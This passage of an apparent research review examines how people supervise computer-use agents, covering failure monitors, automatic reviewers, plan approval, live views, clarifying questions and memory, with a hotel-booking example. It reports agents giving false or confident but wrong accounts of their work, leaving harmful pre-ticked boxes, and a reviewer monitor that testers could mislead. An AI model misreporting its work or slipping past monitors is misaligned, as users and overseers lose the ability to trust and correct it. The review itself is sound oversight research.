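At that setting, the alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of the successful runs. This produced about 30 real alarms and 19 false ones. A more sensitive setting caught 60.6% of failures, but more than half of its alarms were false. False alarms would also make up a larger share if the agent failed less often. If only 5% of tasks failed and the first setting's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in four would be real.

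An alarm can go to a stronger model instead of the user. In one experiment, it went to Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. The researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks with the alarm at its more sensitive setting. The alarm went off in 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Chance differences between runs could explain 13 of those successes.

The main problem for the hotel task is that Kumar and colleagues' monitor caught only 22% of failures in browser tasks, compared with 61% in tasks that used several applications. The monitor works best when an agent struggles for a long time. An agent that quickly books the wrong room and reports success, or carries out a mistaken plan without difficulty, may look completely normal. When a model judged a single screenshot instead, its verdicts were no better than chance.

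### What is left for the user

In the earlier booking example, the expected loss without any check was 3 euros. As a rough estimate, an automatic reviewer that caught 83% of the errors would reduce this to 0.51 euros without interrupting anyone. An attentive user who caught 80% would reduce it to 0.60 euros, but the interruption would cost another 0.50. If the error came from an unstated limit and the reviewer caught only 7%, as Codex's did in the independent test, the loss would still be 2.79 euros.

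A second model is best suited to approving frequent actions whose limits the user has stated, and least suited to approving a payment that depends on an unstated preference. It also can't provide the certainty of a sandbox. OpenAI found ways to mislead Auto-review in testing and does not expect systems of this type to offer guarantees. Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

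An automatic reviewer also changes the user's job. In OpenAI's example, three requests reached the user because the reviewer had refused them and the agent had found no safer way to continue. These are probably harder to judge than the 713 the reviewer approved, and the user has had little reason to follow the work until then. Bainbridge's control-room operators were in a similar position. A user who returns after an hour to such a request has to work out what the agent was doing before judging whether the reviewer was right to stop it.

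## Does watching the agent or approving its plan stop mistakes?

Experiments so far suggest that plans prevent some mistakes, but that people watching an agent often miss mistakes that are visible on the screen. When an automatic reviewer refers a problem to the user, a user who has watched from the start knows how the agent got there, and one who has read the plan knows what the agent was supposed to do. Watching the agent and reading its plan both take more time than answering an occasional approval request.

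### What users see and what they can change

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the split-screen layout used by Operator, Anthropic's computer-use tool and Browser Use, a framework that lets a general-purpose language model control a browser. One panel shows the agent's live screen, and the other shows running text about its plan and actions. Magentic-UI also lists the plan's steps. Tang and colleagues propose adding risk labels to the page itself, such as highlighting a box that the website has ticked in advance.

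Each of these displays could reveal some mistakes in the hotel booking and hide others.

| Display | What the user might notice | What the user might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live screen | The words "non-refundable" beside the chosen room | Better rooms the agent scrolled past |
| Running text | A note that the agent is looking for rooms "under 200 euros per night" | Terms the agent never read |
| List of steps | No step for checking the cancellation terms | A step the agent carried out badly |
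| Risk label | Travel insurance that the site has already ticked | Any risk the software does not recognise |

The user can also pause the agent, take over or edit the plan. Pausing stops the next action but does not undo earlier ones. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), pausing and takeover let people respond when conditions change. For example, if the agent is booking a hotel room and the price rises between the search and the payment page, the plan the user already approved doesn't account for the increase, but a user who is watching can pause the agent.

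### Plans prevent more than they help users stop

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents in a live web environment using four strategies, which differed in how the user and agent divided the work and how closely the user was involved. Plan-based strategies reduced how often agents took problematic actions, but did less to help users stop those actions once they were visible.

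The decision rule for approval requests helps explain the difference. A mistake gets through with probability p × (1 − d), where p is again the chance of an error and d is the chance that the user notices it. Suppose 4% of bookings go wrong and users notice half of the errors, so 2% of bookings contain an error that gets through. A plan that reduces p to 3% lowers that to 1.5%, even if users are no better at noticing errors. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that plans mainly reduce p. A live view is meant to increase d, which seems harder.

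Plans may reduce p partly by making the user's limits explicit. Yang and colleagues found that programming agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions when the request stated what was allowed. A hotel plan that includes "total for both nights under 200 euros" would do something similar.

Chen and colleagues argue that the effect on stopping mistakes was weaker because users had the controls but also had to recognise when their judgement was needed. In Passi and Singh's terms, users had control but could not observe enough to know when to use it. For example, clicking "Reserve" looks the same for a refundable room as for a non-refundable one, and it comes after dozens of harmless clicks.

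The researchers conclude that designers should make the important decisions stand out in time for the user to act, rather than simply involving users as much as possible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and how much users trusted the agent under each strategy depended on the context.

### Why a plausible plan can mislead

Reviewing a plan might also teach users when to trust an agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. The agent used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and worked with simulated services, so nobody could lose real money.

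Some participants could edit the agent's plan before the task started by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Splitting was useful because the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it might do only half of a step such as "book the room and save the confirmation". Some participants could check each action during the task, then accept it, give feedback or choose a different action themselves. The experiment covered all four combinations, including participants who could do both and participants who could do neither.

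Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct result. The researchers counted trust in a plan as well placed if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted all six without editing them would be right half the time.

Involvement helped participants repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, which improved the results, but it did not make their trust more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled them. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and made participants less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse.

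All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, such as the credit card payment, so it is hard to separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of a risky task. Current models write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, but that may not solve the trust problem, because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

A plausible plan for the hotel might be to search for refundable rooms, choose one under 200 euros, book it and save the confirmation. This covers the whole request, but it doesn't make clear whether 200 euros is the price per night, and it has no step for checking the cancellation terms before paying. A user who looks only for wrong steps could approve the plan without noticing these gaps.

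Experienced developers also find it hard to judge how much detail a plan needs. In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them about coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Many put considerable effort into planning. They broke large tasks into small pieces, drafted plans with the agent and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves. One complained that a "high level plan" produces "high level code". For example, if the plan describes a journey with a stop, the agent may write code that includes the stop but has no setting for how long it lasts.

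Several developers then treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One read the plan and looked at the result, but ignored everything in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the agent followed the plan. In the system that Foerster and colleagues built, ordinary software enforces the plan, but most agents have no such constraint. A user who approves the step "check the cancellation terms" has reason to expect the agent to check them, but still has to look at the terms to know whether the room is refundable.

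### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang and colleagues tested supervision on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. They built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 such designs. For example, one site slipped an extra item into the shopping basket, and another made an optional account look compulsory.

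Six agents first ran without supervision. They often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, for instance because they took the first product at a reasonable price. When they did recognise one, they often did nothing about it if acting meant extra work. Two agents noticed a ticked box that shared the user's information and left it ticked. Operator performed best. It avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

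In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings, so they could not redirect Operator. They could pause the video, let it run to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. Their own figures show that people did better when supervising in ten tasks and worse in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation whether or not they were supervising. The table shows how often people avoided the manipulation.

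| Manipulative design | Working alone | Supervising Operator | Operator without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |
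| Extra item in the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| The other ten designs | 70.0% to 100.0% | 90.9% to 100.0% | Avoided them |

On tasks where Operator had avoided the manipulation without help (last column), participants supervising it avoided the manipulation at least 90.9% of the time. Much of that success was probably due to the agent. The outcome depended more on the person in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask, and there supervising participants avoided the manipulation between 25% and 81.8% of the time. They did better on four of those five tasks than people had alone, so supervising may have made them more careful, but they still often approved the wrong thing.

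Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so the figures for any single design are uncertain. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping a task, and many ended one as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This caution helped them avoid manipulations they had not noticed, but a real traveller who stopped the agent would still need to book a room.

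Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Four participants admitted they had paid attention only to the item the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One said they "did not even see other ones". In the hotel task, a user might approve an acceptable room without noticing a cheaper refundable one two rows below it.

The split screen made this worse. Eight participants described switching between the text and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but was not sure. People trying to work out the agent's reasons have less attention left for the website. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend showing reasons and actions together on the page, with a short timeline and an easy way to pause or undo, though their experiment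 did not test that design.

### When people step in

People sometimes step in because watching the agent makes them realise what they want. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a browser agent called CowPilot. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, and the resulting 400 sessions make up a collection named CowCorpus.

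Participants took over to correct errors, to break the agent out of loops and to handle awkward parts of websites such as drop-down menus. They also stepped in when they discovered a preference. Some had asked the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and did not realise they cared about the brand until they saw what it was doing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) mentions "criteria drift" as one source of such changes. Similarly, someone booking a hotel might remember that they need a quiet room when they see the agent open the listing for one facing a main road. Reviewing the plan would probably not have reminded them, because the plan did not mention that room.

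Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they gave control back.

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No typical moment | The agent finishes most tasks alone |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | The user tends to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | The user and agent alternate |
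| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user returns control to the agent |

The researchers chose to use four groups, and 20 people are too few to show that users in general fall into these types. The differences still matter for design, because a pause before payment suits a collaborative user, while someone who usually finishes the task by hand may prefer to be given the open booking page.

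Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, so the agent could ask at those moments and otherwise continue. At each step, the models received the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action.

Predicting when users would step in proved difficult. Users stepped in at about 15% of the steps in the test, so a model that never predicted an intervention would be right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model had the same accuracy, though it did identify some interventions. Its F1 score for interventions, which combines the share of interventions it found with the share of its predicted interventions that were correct, was 0.30 out of 1. Predicting an intervention at every step would score 0.26. The reported accuracy gains of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points are relative to untrained versions of the same models, which were right less than a quarter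 of the time.

The predictions may still be useful. Guo and colleagues built them into the agent and tested it with 16 people, who rated it on effort, control, speed and how well it matched their preferences. Its ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the original system's. However, only four of the 16 had used both versions, and the ratings did not measure whether anyone caught more mistakes.

Even a model that perfectly predicted when users step in would miss the mistakes that users miss. If users routinely overlook a pre-selected insurance policy, a model trained on their behaviour will learn to let the agent continue past it.

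### Too fast to watch, or too slow

The browser agent in CowCorpus took about 13 seconds per step on the set tasks, which gave people some time to look at the page and react. Commands can act much faster. The September deletion removed about 470 files a second, so the developer could have seen the damage in a live view but probably couldn't have prevented most of it.

Many other tasks are slow enough to watch, but watching may not be worth the time. At the earlier booking example's rate of 20 euros an hour, watching a ten-minute booking costs 3.33 euros, more than the 3 euros that even a perfect observer could save. An observer who catches four out of five errors would break even at about seven minutes. One good approval request before payment could catch the same share of errors for 0.50 euros. CowCorpus sessions averaged under two minutes, and watching a task that short costs about 0.65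 euros at most.

The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning during a task. When they did look, they skimmed. One said that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable" for someone who had to move fast. Their agents mostly did small tasks that finished quickly, so there was often little to watch and the developers could check the result instead. A longer task would give them more reason to watch, but watching it would also take more of their time.

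Some developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long task or a conversation with many turns, instead of watching continuously. This may help explain Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, since they may have learned which signs deserve a closer look. But an agent that confidently books the wrong room would give no such sign to them or to the automatic monitor CURA.

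The agent's running commentary is not always reliable either. One developer estimated that 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and said it sounded confident anyway. So a user who can glance at the hotel task only once would do better to look at the payment page than at the commentary.

Users who spot a problem may still find it hard to fix. Two developers found correcting an agent mid-task inefficient and unreliable. One said that the agent did not get back on track even with the right information, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The collaborative users in CowCorpus did hand control back after short interventions, perhaps because choosing an item from a menu is easier than correcting a misunderstanding about the whole task. Restarting is also riskier for a booking than for a code draft, because the agent may already have reserved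 a room, which the user has to check first.

### Supervision without seeing the screen

People who can't see the screen can't use a live view to supervise an agent. Blind people commonly use a screen reader, a program that speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We There Yet?* that existing agents often require users to monitor screenshots or changes on the screen. They built a layer called OLLA that lets screen-reader users give an agent commands, follow its progress and review its actions.

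Eight blind people used OLLA on their own computers for three weeks and issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. It partly completed another 431, about a third, getting through an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before failing. Newer models would probably do better. The participants avoided some sensitive tasks, such as banking, so these figures are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a hotel payment.

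Incomplete work and false reports are especially hard to catch for someone who can't see the screen. One agent, asked to save a Word document as a PDF, found the export option and selected the format but never clicked the final Save button. A sighted user might notice that the window was still open. In another task, an agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. A blind user who doubted that report would have to search the menus with a screen reader, which is the work they had hoped to avoid.

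In interviews, participants wanted the agent to explain what was on the screen and which options were relevant before it acted, not just list the clicks it had completed. If they got stuck during a task, they wanted to know where they were, what had changed and what they could do next. They also wanted the agent to state its assumptions and to stop before actions that were hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

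For the hotel task, such an account might list three refundable rooms the agent has found, with the total price and cancellation deadline of each. The agent would then wait for the user to choose. After the payment, the user would hear whether the booking site had displayed a confirmation and where the agent had saved the file. Sighted users who are cooking or driving while the agent works could use the same account. Kodandaram and colleagues did not measure whether OLLA's descriptions helped people catch errors. Like the running text, a spoken account can repeat the agent's own mistake. It would be more reliable if the software took the price and terms directly from the booking page.

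## When should the agent ask a question, and which one?

A live view or a plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood its user, but the user still has to notice. The agent can raise the doubt itself by asking a clarifying question. Suppose the hotel guest has an early flight home, and the agent can't tell whether they want to stay in the city centre or near the airport. It can guess, or it can ask. Each question takes some of the user's time, and too many would wear people out, just as too many approval requests would.

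### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s. An answer is worth as much as it improves, on average, the choice that follows it. The agent should ask when

expected result of choosing after the answer − expected result of choosing now > cost of asking

The left side is called the value of information. In the hotel task, suppose there is a 30% chance that the user means the airport, and correcting a wrong booking costs 60 euros. The best guess is the centre, and guessing costs 0.30 × 60 = 18 euros on average. If the user always answers correctly, asking removes that whole loss. The interruption and the time to think and reply might be worth 2 euros to the user, so the agent should ask. If the chance of the airport is only 2%, guessing costs 1.20 euros on average and the agent should book without asking. Asking and guessing break even when the chance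 is about one in thirty.

An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. An agent booking a hotel room may have no idea whether the trip is for work or pleasure, but if it would book the same room either way, the answer is useless. An agent that always asked about whatever it was least sure of could end up asking questions like this one.

The agent also has to realise that there is something to ask. If it never occurs to the agent that the user might want the airport, it treats the chance of that as zero and books the centre without asking. An approval request would at least show the user the proposed booking.

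So far the example assumes that the user's answer is always right. But people misread questions, mix up dates or click the first option to get rid of the window. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. Out of 100 such bookings, 30 users want the airport and 70 the centre, and ten give the wrong answer. The agent then makes ten wrong bookings, compared with 30 if it doesn't ask, so the question saves 12 euros per booking instead of the 18 it would save if every answer were right.

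If only ten of the 100 users want the airport, the same error rate makes the question useless. Nine of those ten say "airport", but so do nine of the 90 who want the centre. An "airport" answer is therefore right only half the time, and the agent does no better by asking than by guessing. With two options, a question helps only if the user is less likely to answer wrongly than the agent is to guess wrongly.

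Evasive answers such as "you choose" do less harm, because they give the agent no new information. The table shows how much a question saves before subtracting its cost of 2 euros.

| Chance that the user wants the airport | Every answer correct | 10% of answers wrong | 20% of answers evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.00 euros | 12.00 euros | 14.40 euros |
| 10% | 6.00 euros | 0 euros | 4.80 euros |
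| 2% | 1.20 euros | 0 euros | 0.96 euros |

### Estimating these numbers from a conversation

A real agent has to estimate the 30% itself. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, which uses a language model to estimate each quantity.

In REVOIR's question-answering tests, the model first proposes five things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores, scaled to add up to one, serve as probabilities. The model then writes five candidate questions. For each question, it predicts the user's reply under each of the five meanings, revises the probabilities, drafts an answer and scores how well that draft would serve the user. The value of the question is the average score minus a penalty for asking. REVOIR asks the best question only if its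 value exceeds that of answering straight away.

The user sets a limit on how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty. Beyond it the penalty rises, reaching the value of a perfect answer at twice the limit. Word count is only a rough measure of the attention a message takes, since a short question can still interrupt someone at a bad moment.

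The researchers tested REVOIR on two kinds of task. In one, an agent plans cooking tasks for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other people's preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of the preferences of new simulated people, about six points more than an agent that always asked. Constant questions can therefore annoy users without producing the most accurate results.

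The other task was answering ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. The researchers compared REVOIR, which tries to improve its answer, with a version that tries to reduce its uncertainty. With a small model, that version asked up to nine questions per conversation but scored below REVOIR's best result, which took 5.6 questions.

REVOIR's gain over an ordinary agent varied a lot with the size of the model. With the small model, REVOIR scored 0.544 out of 1 after about four questions, almost the same as the 0.541 scored after 3.8 questions by an agent that simply reasoned before each step, and REVOIR used several times as many tokens. With larger models, it gave clearly better answers than ordinary agents did. More reasoning effort did not help the ordinary agents ask questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few at higher effort, and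 the researchers suspect that it spent the extra effort on writing its answer.

REVOIR also accounted for whether the user could correct it afterwards. In one setting with the small model, it asked 4.4 questions on average when its answer ended the conversation. When the user could reply with a correction, it asked 2.2 and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. The other methods asked more questions in that situation. For the hotel, this suggests the agent should guess when putting together a shortlist. If a wrong shortlist costs the user 1 euro of time, a 30% chance of error has an expected cost of 0.30 euros, which doesn't justify a 2-euro question. The same chance of error does justify the question before a payment, because a mistake there costs more.

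Language models played all the users in these tests. Nine people checked some of the conversations, and in 72 of 89 cases they agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory. REVOIR still performed well when the researchers had the simulated user reply evasively a fifth of the time, with phrases such as "Just go with your best guess". They did not test false answers, which the hotel example suggests are more damaging. None of the tasks involved a real browser or desktop, so these results are better evidence that the rule can work than that it would work for a booking.

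### Agents mostly don't ask, or ask about the wrong thing

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how current agents behave without such a rule. They took 74 web tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model play 44 people, such as retirees, students and busy managers. The simulated user knows the full task but phrases the request as that person might, leaving out some details and adding others. The agent sees only this request but can ask up to five questions. Across nine models, the average share of the task completed fell from 68.9% with the original instruction to 44.1% with the simulated users' wording.

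Users left out the most detail on information tasks, which involve finding and comparing things on live websites. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never asked.

Agents asked questions more often on tasks that involved an action, such as booking a stay or sending an email. Eight of the nine models asked in more than 5% of those runs, and GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5%. Many of these questions were closer to requests for permission than to attempts to find out what the user wanted. Agents asked in 78% of the runs where the user had asked to review first, mostly to confirm, but in only 16% of the runs where the user had told them to go ahead.

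Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the remaining 23% were unrelated to any requirement. In the hotel task, this would be like asking whether the room should be refundable but never mentioning the airport.

Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra again and required it to ask at least one question before acting, but this did not solve the problem. Its completion rate on the users' requests was 42.1%, compared with 43.4% before, a difference that could be due to chance. It also took 9.5 more steps per task. On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, the rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. These instructions needed no clarification, and the simulated user replied with new conditions that hindered the agent.

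The simulated users are a serious limit of the experiment. They added details that were not in the task in 78% of their answers and contradicted the task in 9%. Runs in which the agent received a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs in which the agent asked a question. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the test website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. A real traveller knows which year they are travelling in, so the experiment probably understates what a good question can achieve.

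But real people also realize they want something new partway through a task, as the toothpaste shoppers in CowCorpus did. An agent that adapts to the new request serves its user well but gets a lower score on PersonaCUABench, because the result is scored against the original instruction.

Better questions would fix only part of the loss. Li and colleagues looked for the main cause of the drop in each run that scored lower than the same task with its original wording. In 59.9% of these runs, the agent tried to meet a requirement the user had stated but got it wrong. Requirements the user had never raised accounted for all the lost points in only 17.1%. That share was 22.9% for the simulated older users and 6.2% for the experts. A model played both groups, but it's plausible that real people who know a subject well also say more of what matters.

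An agent can also succeed by guessing what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a first-person video, like that from smart glasses, and a request such as "find one like this". The agent then has to pick the right product, tutorial or place on a simulated website. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to several things in the scene, and the agent could find out which one by asking. Six models asked in only 3 of 168 runs of these tasks, although the prompt listed asking among the available actions.

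They then examined 78 successful runs by four of the models. In 69 of them, the request still had at least two possible readings when the agent made its choice. The agent had guessed correctly, and nothing in the result would show that it had guessed.

Guessing can be sensible when a mistake does little harm, and most of these tasks only involved filling a basket or saving a video. GPT-6.1 Terra, the best of the six models, succeeded in 23 of the 28 tasks. It succeeded in all 28 when the researchers described the target in words, so the five failures probably came from not knowing what the user was pointing at. If it made wrong hotel bookings at that rate, and each one cost 60 euros to correct, guessing would cost an average of nearly 11 euros per booking, far more than the 2-euro question.

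### Training a model to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask questions. ReflectionDPO, for example, uses a teacher model that has access to the user's preferences and a student model that doesn't. The student learns to act as the teacher would and, when it lacks the information to do so, to ask for it. If the teacher booked a hotel near the airport, the student might learn that asking about location would have led it to the same choice. The training signal is the difference a question makes to the action, which is close to the value-of-information rule. But the method doesn't account for the burden each question places on the user.

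Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with this method. On the household tasks, the trained model satisfied 44% of preferences and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. For the ambiguous questions, they adapted the method to the small model themselves. The version that asked most put 3.3 questions to the user and scored 0.451, while the same model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately, without training or questions. The method's inventors might have got better results, but this one suggests that a model can learn to ask questions without learning to use the answers.

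### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that compares forty rooms in the city centre before learning that the user wants one near the airport has to start again. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such delays by removing one piece of information from each task and supplying it later. The experiment ran four models, all now superseded, on 84 task variants from three benchmarks, for more than 6,000 runs in total. The agent received the information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it usually needs with a full instruction. In other runs, it had the information from the start or never received it. The agent could not ask questions, so the experiment measured the effect of timing separately from the agent's skill at noticing missing information.

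The researchers distinguished several kinds of missing information. A missing goal leaves it unclear what the agent should deliver, such as a booking or only a list of hotels. A missing input is a source the agent should use, such as the calendar with the travel dates. A missing constraint leaves a rule or limit unclear, such as whether the 200 euros cover one night or both.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two of the benchmarks. One tests short tasks with software tools and the other tests repairs to computer code.

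| Tasks and missing information | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Software tools, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, information about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but most of its benefit had gone by 30%, when the success rate was 50%. Information about inputs started with a smaller benefit and lost it more gradually. This makes sense because the goal affects every step, whereas an agent can sometimes find the right source by looking around.

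Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than none, which goes further than their results. On the tool tasks, agents succeeded 25% of the time with a late answer about inputs and 33% with no answer, but that is a difference of only about two of the 28 combinations of task and model. On code repair, even the latest answers were clearly better than none. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference.

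In a separate test on the office tasks, agents were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the office tasks are like the tool tasks in this respect, questions about the goal came far too late.

For a booking, when to ask probably depends less on how much of the task is done than on the next step that is hard to undo. The agent needs to know about the airport before it starts comparing rooms, and what the 200 euros cover before it pays. It can leave a question about the file name until the end. Asking everything at the start has drawbacks too. The agent might have found the answer itself, for instance in a calendar entry for a meeting at the airport or in its memory of an earlier trip. Or the question might turn out not to matter, because every refundable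 room in the centre is sold out.

Ideally, a request is clear enough that the agent needs no questions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) estimated how much such requests would help on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. They rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, then ran each task three times to see how often an agent succeeds every time. This consistency matters because an agent that books the right hotel in only two attempts out of three is of little use to a traveller.

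| Model | Average success, original → clarified | Success in all three runs, original → clarified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

The clarified instructions helped all three models, but the models still failed many tasks. An agent's own questions would probably help less, because the researchers took the missing details from the benchmark's scoring scripts. An agent would have to work out what was missing, and its user would have to know the answer.

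In another test, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after each failed attempt, and the agent could retry up to five times. This raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs to 63.2% for GPT-5 and 63.4% for Kimi 2.5. Agents that were told only that they had failed improved less. Some misunderstandings evidently become apparent only after the agent has produced something. A traveller could give this kind of feedback on a shortlist, but repeatedly retrying a payment could cost them money.

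### Grouped questions, offered options and stated assumptions

The wording of a question affects both how much it burdens the user and how likely the answer is to be right. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as which of two definitions of a quarter to use, and often asked more afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a single, broader question, for example about the format of the output. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, but the models differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about which style is better.

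Grouping questions reduces interruptions. Suppose that of the 2 euros a question costs, 1.50 is for the interruption and 0.50 is for reading and answering. Three separate questions then cost 6 euros, but three together cost 3. A question about breakfast that would save the user 1 euro is therefore worth asking only alongside another, such as the question about the airport. The list should stay short, because people who hurry through a list make more mistakes, and a few wrong answers can cancel out the benefit. The agent should also hold back questions that depend on an earlier answer. If only one airport hotel has a refundable room, there's no point in asking about breakfast until the user has chosen the area.

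Offering options makes a question quicker to answer and can show the user what depends on the choice. "Where would you like to stay?" leaves the user to guess what the agent needs to know. A better version might be: "Centre or airport? Refundable rooms cost 186 euros in the centre and 150 at the airport, for both nights." But the agent may leave out what the user really wants, such as a hotel near the conference, and the user may then pick the listed option most like it. An "other" option with space to type reduces that risk.

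For smaller doubts, the agent can state its assumption and carry on: "I'm looking in the centre. Tell me if you'd rather be near the airport." Suppose reading this note takes 0.20 euros' worth of time, and the user notices half of all wrong assumptions. If there is a 2% chance that the user wants the airport, the note prevents an average loss of 0.60 euros, so it is worthwhile even though a question isn't. At 30%, the note prevents 9 euros of loss and a question prevents 18, so the question is better even after its higher cost. Stating the assumption also lets the user see an error that would otherwise have been silent.

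The agent can sometimes avoid choosing. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite about the Santa film, it listed the actors from several versions, and such broad answers often scored better than those of agents that asked questions. A hotel agent could likewise show rooms in both areas, but that gives the user more to read and only postpones the choice until payment. A stated assumption, such as the note about the centre, also needs to appear before payment, either while the agent is still searching or beside the price in the approval request. If the payment is non-refundable, a later note only shows the user what went wrong.

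## What should the agent remember between tasks?

An agent that saves the answer to a question doesn't have to ask it again. Suppose a traveller on a business trip asks for a hotel near the centre, and the agent saves this as a preference. In July the same person asks for a refundable room for a family holiday. Because the agent finds the saved preference, it doesn't ask about location. It searches only the centre and books a room there, although the family wanted to be near the beach.

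A preference is one of four things an agent may keep after a task, and each affects supervision differently.

| What the agent keeps | Hotel example | How it helps the user | How it can weaken supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | "Near the centre" | Fewer repeated questions | An old preference replaces a question the agent should have asked |
| Standing permissions | "Always allow" for a booking site | Fewer approval requests | Actions the user never considered go ahead without a request |
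| History of actions | The last hotel, its dates and its price | Something to inspect | Past mistakes can look like habits |
| State of unfinished work | Room chosen, payment still to come | A place to resume | The agent continues with an outdated price or plan |

### How a memory reaches the next task

*MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of memory into three steps. The agent condenses a record of past activity into a memory bank, retrieves what a new request needs, and then acts with the retrieved text in its context. The context is the material the model reads before choosing each action.

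AppMem goes through a user's phone history ten screenshots at a time. For each app in a batch, a model writes an entry with the app's name, what happened, details such as prices, the start and end times, and whether the user had finished. If the latest entry for that app is marked unfinished, the model merges the new one into it. When a request arrives, the model predicts which apps are relevant, reads only their entries and picks out the useful facts. If these aren't enough, it tries other apps, for up to three rounds.

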